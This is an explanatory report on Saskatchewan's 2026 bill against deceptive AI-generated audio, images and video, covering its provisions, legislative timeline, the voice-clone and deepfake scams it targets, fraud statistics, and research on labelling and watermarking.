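# Saskatchewan's 2026 bill on deceptive AI content

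## What is the bill, and where does it stand?

On 17 November 2026, Tim McLeod, the justice minister of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, introduced a bill against using artificial intelligence to deceive the public. The bill covers convincing fake audio, images and video, such as a phone call that imitates a grandchild's voice or an online advertisement in which a politician seems to recommend an investment.

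*Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting use of fake AI content to deceive public* (Simes, 2026), a Canadian Press report, describes the bill's main provisions. Victims of deceptive AI content could sue the people who made it. A court could set and award compensation, and could force the makers to destroy the content and take it off platforms. Makers would also have to clearly mark AI content that people could reasonably believe is authentic. Parody and satire would stay lawful as long as they are not manipulative. The province calls the bill Canada's first legislative framework for deceptive AI, according to *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (Kervin, 2026).

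Such material is commonly called a "deepfake", a blend of "fake" and "deep learning", the technique behind most modern AI. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. It can be entirely synthetic, or it can be a genuine recording with one part changed, such as the words and lip movements in a real speech. Voice cloning means using AI to imitate a particular person's voice. The software takes a recorded sample of speech, captures the traits that make the voice recognisable (pitch, accent, rhythm), and can then read out any typed text in that voice. Voice cloning also has honest uses. For example, a patient who is about to lose the power of speech can have a clone made and go on talking with it. The Saskatchewan government's term for what it wants to stop is "deceptive artificial media", which emphasises the deceit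 rather than the technique.

McLeod is the bill's sponsor. Simes gives neither its number nor its title, but the number is almost certainly higher than 65. Government bills are numbered in order of introduction, and Cairns (2026), in *Saskatchewan bill targets human trafficking with new reporting rules*, reported that Bill No. 65 had its first reading on 2 November. More importantly, the public account of the bill lacks its exact definitions, any ceiling on compensation, any duties for the platforms themselves, and the date it would take effect. It is also unclear whether makers of deepfakes would face fines or only lawsuits. McLeod told reporters that policing agencies would enforce the law, which hints at some kind of offence, but most of the remedies in Simes's report are ones a victim would get by suing.

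### The promise in the throne speech

The bill came exactly three weeks after the government promised it in the throne speech of 27 October 2026. A throne speech opens each new session of the legislature and sets out what the government means to do. The government writes it, and the lieutenant-governor, who represents the Crown in the province, reads it aloud. The October speech covered care homes, impaired driving and assisted dying, among many other subjects, and promised an act prohibiting "the misuse of AI-generated voices and images" in elections, consumer transactions and the protection of privacy. paNOW's *Senior care, MAID and AI* (2026) gives titles for several of the other planned laws, such as *The Safer Homes for Seniors Act*, but only this description for the one on AI.

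The bill as Simes describes it covers two of those three areas. Phone scams fall under consumer protection, and AI-generated intimate images, which McLeod said the bill would apply to, are a matter of privacy. Simes does not mention elections. A general rule against deceptive content might well cover a fake video of a candidate without mentioning elections, or the government may be keeping elections for a separate law. It is unclear from McLeod's reported remarks which is the case.

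Premier Scott Moe, who leads the governing Saskatchewan Party, explained the promise to reporters on the day of the speech, calling it "the second part of the conversation around AI". He said the first part is about where the AI is stored and under which law, while the second is about what guidelines the province can put on its use, particularly for nefarious or criminal purposes. He expected similar initiatives, and consultation, at the federal level over the coming months and years. Simes recalls that Moe had earlier raised concerns about online deepfakes that used his likeness to promote cryptocurrency schemes.

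The first part of Moe's conversation appears to be about a particular data centre. paNOW reported that the government's throne speech included one of the biggest AI data centres, in Regina, among the helpful uses of AI. A data centre is a site full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere, and AI needs a great many of them. The telecommunications company Bell plans to build this one in the rural municipality of Sherwood, just outside the city. The government therefore came into the autumn session courting the AI industry and promising to police AI's misuse, and it can do both fairly easily under Moe's two-part account. The bill fits that account, because the duties in Simes's report fall on people who create deceptive content, and he mentions none for companies that build or house AI models.

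### From first reading to law

A Saskatchewan bill becomes law in stages, and McLeod's tabling of this one was only the first stage that the public sees. Before tabling a bill, a minister gives notice that it is coming and usually says little else. *Justice bills coming on mandatory testing, MAID, opioid damages* (Cairns, 2026) reports that when McLeod gave notice in late October of a different bill, on compulsory testing for infectious diseases, he could discuss its purpose but not its details until it was before the assembly.

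First reading is the formal introduction of the bill, without debate. At second reading, the minister argues for the bill, the opposition responds, and members vote on whether to accept it in principle. A committee then reviews the text clause by clause, and its members can question the minister and propose amendments. Third reading is the final vote. The lieutenant-governor then gives royal assent, the formal approval that makes the bill law. The law may not take effect immediately, because an act can set a later date for coming into force or let cabinet choose one.

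Two bills from the previous session give an idea of how long the legislative process takes. The first is Bill No. 40, a minor bill on animal protection. The Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan's *Debates and Proceedings (Hansard)* (2025), the official record, documents its progress. A minister introduced it on 19 November 2025, almost the same time of year as the AI bill. Second reading began on 24 November, and debate continued on 4 December and 3 March 2026. Third reading came on 28 April, a little over five months after the bill's introduction.

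Most of that time went on second reading, and for much of it members were not discussing animals. The assembly debates many bills in parallel. A member speaks on one, the debate adjourns, and another member resumes it on a later day. Sixteen bills were in that queue on 4 December 2025, and eighteen on 3 March. The winter break accounts for the rest of the delay. Judging by Hansard's numbering, the assembly sat on only two days between those dates, so a bill that has not cleared second reading when members leave in December will wait until about March.

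The other bill, *The Defamation Act*, is a closer comparison because it also came from McLeod's department and dealt with harmful material online. It replaced a libel law from 1909. The government introduced it on 4 November 2025, according to Law360 Canada's *Saskatchewan introduces legislation to modernize defamation laws*, and second reading began the next day. It was in the same queue as the animal bill in December and March. The spring sitting closed on 14 May 2026, according to the Government of Saskatchewan's *Spring Sitting of the Legislature Advances Government's Commitment to Protecting Saskatchewan* (2026), so the bill must have passed by then. It took effect on 1 October, according to paNOW's *Saskatchewan updates defamation laws to reflect the digital age* (2026), nearly eleven months after it was introduced and at least four and a half months after it passed.

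If the AI bill keeps to the same pace, it would pass in April or May 2027, and people might have to wait until that autumn to use it. This forecast rests on only two bills, and the assembly can move faster. On 14 April 2026, a heritage recognition bill finished second reading, went through a committee of all the members and passed third reading in a single afternoon, although its second reading had begun the previous November. On 4 December 2025, a spending bill had its second and third readings together and received royal assent the same day, but spending bills are a special case because the government needs the money. Nothing McLeod is reported to have said about deepfakes suggests a similar rush.

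A bill that has not passed when a session ends dies, and its sponsor has to start again in the next one. *NDP reintroduce bills that died during the previous session* (Cairns, 2026) reported that the opposition brought back six such bills on 2 November 2026. Those were private members' bills, which come from members outside the cabinet and seldom pass without the government's help. A minister's bill is much less likely to die this way, since the government has the votes to advance it.

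As of early December 2026, the latest stage on public record for the AI bill is its introduction. Second reading has probably begun, since it started one day after introduction for the defamation bill and five days after for the animal bill. But there is no news coverage of a second-reading speech, a vote or a referral to committee for the AI bill.

### Who would vote for it

The governing Saskatchewan Party can pass the bill alone. A bill needs only a majority of the members who vote, and the government won the vote on the throne speech by 32 to 21 on 5 November 2026. An opposition amendment declaring that the assembly had lost confidence in the government failed by the same margin (Cairns, 2026, *Throne speech passes as Bell AI, seniors’ care dominate debate*). Unless the government changes its mind or some of its own members rebel, the bill will pass in some form.

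The opposition's position on the bill is unclear. The coverage includes no response from the New Democratic Party (NDP), the only other party of any size in the assembly. Simes quotes McLeod and Rod McKendrick of the Saskatchewan Seniors Mechanism, a seniors' group. McKendrick spoke alongside the minister and welcomed the bill as another tool for people targeted by scammers.

NDP leader Carla Beck sharply criticized the throne speech as a whole, saying it held no new ideas and would do nothing for families without a doctor or for crowded classrooms. Her reaction to the planned law on care homes may be a better guide to how the party will treat the AI bill. 650 CKOM's *Sask. NDP and critics slam ‘same old’ Throne Speech agenda* (2026) reports that she welcomed that law but asked for more detail, so that people could judge whether it would make any difference. The party could easily take the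 same line on deepfakes, since it presumably doesn't want to defend scammers.

On AI more broadly, the NDP has focused on the Bell data centre. Cairns describes a week of question periods in early November in which the party accused the government of hiding the terms of the deal. It tried and failed to bring an emergency motion to make the government's memorandum of understanding with Bell public. It also asked about US President Donald Trump's financial ties to companies in the project. NDP member Aleana Young challenged the government to name a single place where data centres had lowered power bills. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for the provincial power utility, SaskPower, answered that the centre would bring the utility significant new revenue.

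Those complaints are irrelevant to whether a victim should be able to sue the maker of a deepfake, and a member could consistently oppose the data centre and vote for the bill. The dispute could still affect the debate. Moe linked the two subjects in October, so the NDP could ask why the province's guidelines cover people who misuse AI but apparently not the companies that supply it. Committee is the natural place to ask, since McLeod would have to answer with the text of the bill in front of him.

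## What harms is the bill meant to address?

McLeod and McKendrick discussed three harms with reporters on 17 November: phone calls from scammers posing as grandchildren, fake videos of Premier Moe promoting cryptocurrency schemes, and AI-generated intimate images. All three happen in Canada, but they involve AI to different degrees. McKendrick gave the phone calls as an example, but police accounts of recent cases in Saskatchewan describe no confirmed use of AI in such calls.

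### The call from a grandchild

Police call this the grandparent scam or emergency scam, and it worked for years without AI. A version using a cloned voice would start with a recording of the grandchild. SecurityBrief Australia, a technology news site, says scammers can get one from social media posts, voicemail greetings and other online clips. Social media can also supply the names and family details that make the story believable. The scammer then types what the cloned "grandchild" should say. Earlier synthetic voices often sounded robotic, but newer ones are much harder for a listener to recognize as fake.

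The scam begins with a call from someone who sounds upset and claims to have been in a crash or a traffic stop and to need money to get out of jail. 650 CKOM reported in December 2025 that seniors in Regina told police the distressed caller quickly passed the phone to a supposed lawyer, police officer or judge. That handover would make the scam much easier to carry out with a cloned voice, because the imitation has to last for only a few sentences before the victim expects to hear a stranger. Sobbing also hides many flaws in the imitation.

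The stranger says a "gag order" is in force and the victim will be punished for telling anyone. This keeps the victim from phoning the real grandchild, which would end the scam at once. The Saskatchewan RCMP's *Grandparent scam continues to victimize in Saskatchewan* (2026) reports that scammers in the Battlefords area used the names of real lawyers and made one victim use a specific name and a passcode when paying. (The RCMP, or Royal Canadian Mounted Police, is the national force and polices much of the province.)

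Some scammers send a courier to the victim's door for the cash. Others tell the victim to take it to a cryptocurrency ATM and scan a barcode, which sends the money to the scammer's account. Canadian courts take bail money at the courthouse and do not appoint couriers to collect it, and the police never phone to ask for it.

Five people in Saskatoon lost more than $45,000 between 24 and 27 November 2025 to someone posing as a grandson who had been in a collision (Saskatoon Police Service, *Two Arrested In Grandparent Scam*, 2025). Six more victims in and around Regina lost over $40,000 (Saskatchewan RCMP, *Warning*, 2025). Regina police arrested a man and a woman from Quebec on 2 December, and investigators recovered about $20,000. The man was later sentenced to 212 days in jail and 36 months of probation, and must pay restitution (Gray, *Man and woman from Quebec sentenced for roles in Saskatchewan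 grandparent scam*, 2026). Police had charged the pair with ordinary fraud, which seems to contradict McKendrick's remark that the authorities can do nothing because there is no legislation.

However, police linked the pair to collecting the cash. Sergeant Dave Krieger of the Regina police told 650 CKOM that the callers were not in Saskatchewan, and that organized crime groups send others into the province to pick up the money. If anyone cloned a voice for these calls, police probably never caught that person.

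Neither police force mentioned a cloned voice when announcing the arrests. The Saskatchewan RCMP notice from April 2026 warns only that scammers can use AI. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *World Elder Abuse Awareness Day* (2026), a bulletin from the national body that collects fraud reports, describes the scam without mentioning AI. The callers may have used cloning in some of these cases, but a good actor on a poor phone line could also have been convincing without it.

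### The premier and the cryptocurrency advertisements

The use of AI is much better documented in the fake endorsements by Moe, although they seem to have started without it. The first official warning was *Investor Alert* (2025), issued on 14 March by the province's financial regulator, the Financial and Consumer Affairs Authority of Saskatchewan. It warned of fake news articles on social media claiming that Moe endorsed two cryptocurrency trading platforms, CanCap and BitCan. Neither was registered to sell investments in the province. Making such an article requires only a photograph of the premier and some invented text.

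By the summer of 2025, online video advertisements were using Moe's likeness and voice to promote cryptocurrency schemes, and some also featured Prime Minister Mark Carney, according to Global News' *Saskatchewan's Moe trying to track down creators of AI 'deepfakes'* (2025). The regulator issued a second alert about Moe's image on 30 July, and the next day he warned his followers on social media about AI deepfakes of himself and others. The Financial and Consumer Affairs Authority of Saskatchewan's *FCAA News Releases* lists five alerts about Carney's image between early June and early September 2025, and two about Moe's that year.

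In these schemes, a deepfake of a familiar politician makes an unknown company look safe, and the viewer signs up. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026) explains that victims may then see invented balances and profits in their accounts on the platform, which encourage them to deposit more. People who have lost money may later hear from someone posing as the police or a recovery firm, who offers to get it back for a fee.

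There is no public figure for losses to the Moe advertisements, but similar cases involving Prime Minister Carney suggest how large such losses can be. Foran's *Ontario senior bilked out of $900K after falling victim to crypto scam* (2026) describes an 86-year-old woman in Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, who put more than $900,000 into a fake cryptocurrency platform in a scam that used a deepfake of Carney. There may also be a case in Saskatchewan, though the source is a trade site rather than the police or a court. BrokersView's *Canadian Senior Loses Savings to AI-Generated Deepfake Scam, Highlighting Expanding Fraud Problem* describes a 70-year-old retired teacher who invested after seeing what looked like a CBC News segment about Carney on his smart TV.

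Nobody has publicly identified the people behind the Moe videos. Moe said in August 2025 that his government was doing whatever it could to find them. McLeod told reporters in November 2026 that he couldn't discuss any details of the search, Simes reported. The regulator believes organized crime rings outside Canada run many investment scams of this type, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Scams and digital fraud on the rise in Saskatchewan* (2025).

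Devan Mescall, a business professor at the University of Saskatchewan, told the regional broadcaster Golden West that the usual signs of a fake are getting harder to spot, while the tools are getting easier to use. Those signs include blurring around the eyes, hands and hairline, irregular blinking, and shadows in the wrong place. Making a convincing fake of someone used to take video from several angles, but software is getting to the point where it can generate a whole moving body from one photograph. After the Moe videos appeared, Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a centre on AI and conflict at the University of Regina, told 650 CKOM that even trained professionals struggle to spot the best fakes. These are expert opinions, not measurements of how often people are fooled, but both men follow the technology closely and agree on where it is heading.

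Mescall's main advice is to ask whether the content is reasonable. Moe is unlikely to promote cryptocurrency, so a sceptical viewer could reject that video without examining the footage. But the test failed for the retired teacher, who found the fake reasonable because he thought the investment could be another of Carney's initiatives. Mescall also pointed out that scammers exploit what people want to believe. A grandparent who hears what sounds like a grandchild crying has even less chance to weigh the evidence calmly.

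### Intimate images

AI-generated intimate images received the least attention at the bill's launch, and Simes mentions them in a single clause. These are nude or sexual pictures of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with AI, usually without that person's consent.

Intimate deepfakes are an odd fit for a bill about deceiving the public. In the two scams, the viewer or listener believes something false and loses money. An intimate deepfake mainly hurts the person it depicts, and it can do so even if nobody is deceived. If a teenager's classmates pass around a fake nude of her, she is humiliated even if they all know it is fake. A clear "made with AI" mark on the picture would not help her much, but an order to destroy it might.

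Fraud statistics are a poor measure of this harm because most cases involve no payment. A threat to publish a fake nude unless the victim pays would presumably count as extortion, but national extortion figures also include callers who pose as police and threaten arrest or deportation. Other provinces are concerned enough to legislate. Nova Scotia introduced a bill in September 2026 to extend its protections to people in intimate images that AI created or altered (Fitzpatrick, 2026, *Nova Scotia to expand protections for people affected by AI-generated intimate images*).

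### How much fraud is there?

Canadians reported losing more than $704 million to fraud in 2025, in over 112,000 reports, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026). They reported losing about $351 million in the first half of 2026, which is almost exactly the same pace. The table lists the types of fraud the centre singled out in 2026, with losses in millions of Canadian dollars.

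| Type of fraud | How it typically works | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | A fake platform or opportunity, sometimes with a false endorsement | 351 | 139.6 |
| Spear phishing | A message that seems to come from a boss or supplier redirects a payment | 67.9 | 57.7 |
| Bank investigator | A caller poses as the victim's bank or the police | 37.4 | 28.6 |
| Extortion | Threats, often from a fake official | 23 | 25.5 |
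| Recovery | Someone offers to get back money lost to an earlier fraud | 25.9 | 13.7 |

Investment fraud is by far the largest type, but it was running below its 2025 pace. Spear phishing, bank investigator fraud and extortion were all well above theirs, and all three often depend on posing as a person or institution the victim trusts. These increases could reflect the use of AI, but they could equally reflect ordinary impersonation, which needs only a spoofed phone number or a hacked email account. Much of this impersonation is also done in writing, and the provisions Simes describes are for audio and visual content, so a fake invoice from a supplier would probably fall outside the bill even if AI wrote it.

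The grandparent scam makes up a small part of the national total. It was not among the centre's top ten types of fraud for 2025, either by number of reports or by money lost. Prize fraud ranked tenth by losses at $5.7 million, so reported losses to the grandparent scam must have been lower, at under 1% of the total. But a loss of $26,000, the top of the range in the Saskatoon cases, can be devastating for a victim.

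All these figures are too low, because most victims never come forward. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre estimates that people report only 5% to 10% of fraud, and Krieger said that shame keeps many victims quiet. Multiplying the reported losses by ten or twenty would overstate the total, because people are presumably more likely to report losing a house deposit than losing $50.

Figures for Saskatchewan are less complete. The province's RCMP received 3,532 fraud reports in 2024, up from 1,950 in 2014, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Fraud Prevention Month* (2026). The financial regulator opened 37 files on investment fraud in 2024, involving losses of nearly $3.7 million. But the Saskatchewan RCMP (2025) counted about $5.3 million in losses from all kinds of financial fraud in the north of the province alone in the four months to March 2025. Each agency records only some of the fraud, and adding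 their figures could count some victims twice.

The regulator's more recent numbers measure its workload rather than victims' losses. The Financial and Consumer Affairs Authority of Saskatchewan's *Annual Report 2025-2026* lists 113 complaints and investigations about securities in the year to March 2026, three fewer than the year before, and one enforcement action. It also describes a national effort in which securities regulators helped shut down more than 7,500 fake investment sites in about eight months. Those sites might have used deepfakes, stolen photographs or neither.

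### How much of it involves AI?

None of these Canadian totals has a separate count for scams that used AI. The Anti-Fraud Centre sorts reports by the scammer's story, such as a fake job or romance, and the same story can be told with or without AI. Victims may not know whether AI was used. Someone who believed they were talking to their grandson has little to go on afterwards except the memory of a short, frightening call, and without a recording an investigator has nothing to analyse.

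Police also have little reason to find out whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, because it makes no difference to a fraud case against a courier. Prosecutors have to link the courier to a dishonest scheme and the victim's money. The callers know whether the voice was synthetic, but they are often in another province or country. The question is easier to settle for video advertisements, because a copy may survive and the politician shown can confirm that he never said the words.

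The City of London Police counted 956 fraud reports in 2025-26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Scammers are probably using AI more, but some of the rise could come from victims who have heard about deepfakes and now suspect one. The count also excludes victims who never realised that the voice or video was fake, and there will be more of them as fakes improve.

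## Which AI content would be covered, and what would have to be labelled?

The bill's rule on deception and its labelling duty both apply in the worst cases, such as a fake video of the premier selling cryptocurrency, but in many ordinary cases only one does. The labelling duty might apply even to content that harms nobody.

### What counts as deceptive

According to Simes, the government says it is concerned that deceptive artificial media exploit the public, undermine trust and create financial hardship. These reasons for a law do not specify what a victim would have to prove.

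The biggest unknown is whether the creator must have meant to deceive. Suppose a man makes a lifelike fake of the premier as a joke for friends, who all know it is fake, but one of them posts it publicly and thousands of strangers believe it. The man would probably not be liable if the bill requires intent, but he could be if it only requires that the content misleads people. McLeod's remarks suggest that intent matters, since he spoke of people "attempting to deceive or target vulnerable individuals". But a minister's remarks to reporters are a weak guide to how a court would read the bill.

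Intimate images need different wording because they can do harm without deceiving anyone. The obvious solution is a separate clause that makes consent the test, and the bill may well have one.

The reported provisions don't mention elections, which federal law now partly covers. BetaKit's *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures* describes Bill C-25, which makes it illegal to create or distribute an image or voice imitation that people are likely to mistake for a candidate, a party leader or certain other political figures. But C-25 amends the Canada Elections Act, which governs federal votes, so covering fakes of candidates for the Saskatchewan legislature would take a provincial rule. If the general wording of McLeod's bill supplies one, it will matter whether only the candidate in the video counts as a victim or also a voter who believed it.

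### The room for parody and satire

McLeod said people could go on expressing themselves if a piece is "all meant in good fun" and does not amount to defamation or deception. (Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation.)

Satire loses its protection if it is "manipulative", which is a hard word to apply. A good deal of political satire is meant to change how people see a politician, and a hostile lawyer could call that manipulation. If the word only means "deceptive", the exemption adds little, because satire that fools nobody isn't deceptive anyway. The bill would help comedians more if it protected satire that a reasonable viewer would recognize as satire, even when a few people are fooled.

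### When a label is required

Creators would have to clearly mark AI content that people could reasonably believe is authentic. A cartoon dragon, for example, would not need a label even if it were made entirely with AI. Kervin similarly describes a duty to disclose AI use only in certain circumstances.

The word "reasonably" suggests an objective test, in which a court would ask what a sensible person would make of the content, regardless of what the creator intended. That makes the duty easier to apply than the rule on deception, but the court still has to decide how that person came across the content. Someone who watches a video twice on a large screen will notice more than someone who sees four seconds of it on a phone. It is also unclear whether the court should imagine an average adult or the creator's intended audience, which in many scams is elderly.

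Saskatchewan's threshold for labelling may be lower than the threshold for the federal ban. C-25 covers imitations that people are "likely" to mistake for the real person, while Saskatchewan's test, as reported, is whether people "could" reasonably believe the imitation is real. A clip that would fool one sensible viewer in five might therefore need a label in Saskatchewan but fall outside the federal ban.

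Either way, the duty will apply to more content as AI improves. Good voice clones probably meet the test already. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people recordings of real voices and their clones. Listeners thought the clone and the original were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. These listeners were in a study about voices, so they had more reason to be suspicious than someone answering the phone.

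The test also seems to cover much more than deepfakes, since Simes's description doesn't limit it to content about people. An AI image of a tornado outside Moose Jaw could reasonably pass for a photograph, and so could a picture of an empty living room to which an estate agent has added AI furniture. Requiring a label on the tornado image makes sense, because people might flee or call for help. The case for labelling the living room picture is much weaker, and the bill may contain exceptions for such images that news reports have not mentioned.

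"Creator" also needs a definition. If a car dealer hires an agency, and the agency hires a freelancer who makes a radio advertisement with a California company's AI voice generator, any of the four could be the creator. People who only repost a fake seem to have no duty to label it, even if they crop out the label first.

### Four test cases

The bill may not cover a scammer who phones a grandmother in Regina using a clone of her grandson's voice, even though McKendrick described this situation when the minister presented the bill. The reported remedies, destroying content and taking it off platforms, suit a file that somebody has posted. A scammer who types lines for the cloned voice to speak during a call may leave no file, and he deceives one person rather than the public. If the bill defines content as something published, it will not cover the call. If the bill does cover the call, the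 scammer would have to say during it that the voice is artificial, which he won't do.

The labelling duty could also burden people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. For example, a patient who has lost her speech might book a dentist's appointment using an AI clone of her own voice, which the receptionist could reasonably take for live speech. A court might call the audio authentic because the voice and the words are hers. On a stricter reading, she would have to begin every call with a disclaimer. A one-sentence exemption for assistive uses would fix this.

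An obvious joke video of a politician, such as one of the premier riding a moose down the Trans-Canada Highway at 200 kilometres an hour, needs no label because no sensible viewer would believe it. Politicians use this kind of AI content themselves. In July 2026 the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, posted an AI-generated video of Toronto's CN Tower taking off like a rocket, according to The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026). A joke can stop being obvious if the absurd part comes at the end and someone cuts it off, but the person who made the cut should be held responsible for that.

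**A realistic satirical clip without a label.** A comedian posts a lifelike video of the premier announcing a tax on snow shovels at a realistic news conference. This is the hardest of the four cases. The comedian means no harm and most of her followers will get the joke, so she has a good defence against a claim of deception. But a stranger could reasonably believe the clip, at least at first, and that is the reported trigger for a label. Whether she needs one depends on whether the satire exemption covers the labelling duty or only the rule on deception. Simes's summary fits both readings. C-25 also exempts parody and satire, so a similar question would arise under federal law if she posted a clip of a federal party leader. A label would spoil a deadpan joke, but adding one is the safe course until the bill's wording is public.

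A cosmetics company might photograph a real woman for an advertisement and use AI to remove a stray hair and brighten the background. Almost anyone would believe the picture is authentic, and in most respects it is. The need for a label depends on whether "AI content" includes real photographs that software has altered, and on how large the alteration must be. Many phones now use AI to sharpen or brighten ordinary snapshots, so a rule with no minimum level of alteration would require labels on a huge number of family photos.

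The same company might use AI to erase the woman's wrinkles in an advertisement for wrinkle cream. The change is small, but it fakes the result the buyer is paying for, so it looks deceptive as well as unlabelled. A sensible threshold would therefore depend much more on whether the alteration could change a viewer's mind about something important than on how many pixels were altered.

### How creators can mark content, and how marks disappear

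The reported phrase "clear markings" most naturally means a notice that people can see or hear. On a video, this could be a caption that stays on screen. On an audio recording, it would be a spoken sentence, ideally at the start. People need no special equipment to notice these markings, but they are the easiest kind to remove. Anyone can crop an image, blur a corner of a video or trim the opening seconds of a recording. A notice in the text of a social media post is lost when someone saves and reposts the video. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in autumn 2025, each video carried a visible moving logo. About a week later, the news site 404 Media reported that tools for removing it were widely available online.

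An invisible watermark is harder to remove than a visible caption. As the AI generator produces the content, it makes tiny changes to the pixels or sound in a pattern that people can't notice. A matching detector, usually run by the company that made the generator, later looks for the pattern. Because the pattern is spread across the whole file, it can survive some cropping and compression that would remove a caption in the corner.

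Determined people can still defeat watermarks. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, describe a tool they built to remove them in *UnMarker: A Universal Attack on Defensive Image Watermarking*. The tool needs no access to the detector and no knowledge of the particular watermark. It alters the image's frequencies, the mix of coarse and fine patterns that make up the picture, because a watermark must be stored there to survive ordinary editing. After the attack, detectors recognized at most 43% of the images, even with the most resistant watermark tested. Scammers often don't need such a tool, because some AI models are free to download and run at home, and a user who controls the software can switch the watermark off.

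Text can also be watermarked by making a model slightly more likely to choose certain words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI company Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its model Claude, and that experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse. This would matter little to the Saskatchewan bill, which seems to cover only audio and images.

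Provenance data is a record of how a file was made and what happened to it afterwards, which the camera or editing program attaches to the file. The camera or program also adds a digital signature, which becomes invalid if the record or the picture is later changed. The best-known system is Content Credentials, which many large technology and media companies support. The signature makes the record hard to forge but does not keep it attached to the file. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms discard such data when they process an upload.

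In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with Content Credentials, a form of provenance data, to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was fake, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. The test used only one video, and platforms may have improved since. A creator in Saskatchewan who relied on provenance data alone would still be taking a risk, because a "clear" label presumably has to be clear to the viewer.

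The methods work best together. A caption informs ordinary viewers, while a watermark or provenance record can help an investigator after someone has cut off the caption. The watermark or record could also protect the creator, who may later have to show that she labelled the original.

### What labels do to belief and sharing

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein, Péloquin-Skulski and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images across two experiments. Some participants saw no label, some saw a label saying the image was made with AI, and others saw a label warning that they could be misled. Every label reduced belief in the claim that went with the image, but the labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the post. As reported, the Saskatchewan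 bill would require labels that only disclose the use of AI.

A label may not fully protect a person shown in a damaging deepfake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with about 670 participants in all. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were first warned that it was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but the video still affected many participants' judgments of the person's guilt, including those of some who believed the warning. A label should work better against a cryptocurrency scam, because a viewer who learns that the premier never endorsed the platform loses the main reason to invest.

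If some fakes carry a warning, people may assume that everything else is genuine. In one experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand, 2020), 1,568 Americans looked at true and false news headlines and decided which ones they would consider sharing. With no warnings anywhere, they were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers stamped some of the false headlines "false", the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without a stamp.

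Those stamps were verdicts on whether a story was true, which is a stronger signal than a note about AI. But *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker, Raphael and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with AI labels. More than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe rated claims paired with human-made or AI-generated pictures. False claims were less believable with a labelled AI picture than with an unlabelled one, as supporters of labels would hope. But true claims also became less believable when the picture had a label, and false claims with human-made pictures became more believable once labels were in use elsewhere.

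A labelling law would therefore quite likely make unlabelled deepfakes somewhat more convincing, though the size of the effect in Saskatchewan is hard to guess. These people were all answering questions in an online study, with no money at stake and no crying relative on the phone. The effect should also shrink if people learn that criminals ignore the rule. Pennycook and his colleagues found that it disappeared when they added a "true" stamp to some of the true headlines, because participants then no longer took a missing stamp as a sign of approval. Provenance data on genuine photographs and news footage might work the same way, if platforms displayed it.

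### Why would a fraudster add a label?

The grandparent scam is already fraud, and someone willing to risk prison for it will not worry about leaving off a label. The people who comply will mostly be advertisers, comedians and hobbyists, who were not the problem. Together with the experiments above, this is a serious objection, because labels on honest people's content could slightly help those who set out to deceive.

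The best reply is that a breach of the labelling duty is easier to prove in court than deliberate deception. A victim who alleges deliberate deception needs evidence of what the creator was thinking. Under the labelling duty, she would need to show only that he made the content with AI, that people could reasonably believe it and that it had no clear mark. Financial regulation has long worked this way. Saskatchewan's regulator could warn investors about CanCap and BitCan without proving a scam, because it could easily check that neither platform had registered.

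This reply is valid but limited. The victim still has to find the creator, who may be as hard to trace as the makers of the Moe videos. She also has to prove that AI was used, which is seldom possible for an unrecorded phone call. It is unclear whether a missing label would be enough to win a case on its own or would only support a claim of deception.

The rule would probably be most useful against people who fall between honest advertisers and organized criminals. A local business might use a cloned celebrity voice because everyone else seems to be doing it, or a political group might post a realistic fake and call it "just a meme" when someone complains. These people can be identified and found, and many would add a label if the law clearly required one.

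The bill also needs to stop creators from treating a label as permission to publish harmful content. A tiny "AI" in the corner of a fake investment advertisement should not excuse the advertisement, and no label should excuse a fake nude. The reported provisions do not seem to protect labelled content in this way, but stating in the act that a label is no defence would prevent some disputes.

### How the European Union and Ottawa approach labelling

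The European Union avoids part of the fraudster problem by starting with the companies that make the AI. Its AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls the first-ever legal framework on AI, sets out labelling duties in Article 50. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, notes that they went ahead even though the EU had put penalties for high-risk AI on hold. Generators already on the market seem to have had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, under a deal EU lawmakers reached in May.

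Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, notes that Article 50 puts obligations on both providers and deployers. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must build their generators so that the output carries a mark that software can detect, as far as that is technically feasible. Deployers, those who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes to the audience. A video that a scammer makes with a mainstream generator therefore carries a hidden mark unless he removes it.

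| Rule | Who must label | What needs a label | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan's bill | Creators | AI content that people could reasonably believe is authentic | Allowed if not manipulative; unclear whether it needs a label |
| EU Article 50, providers | Companies that develop AI generators | Synthetic audio, images, video and text, with a machine-readable mark | No exception |
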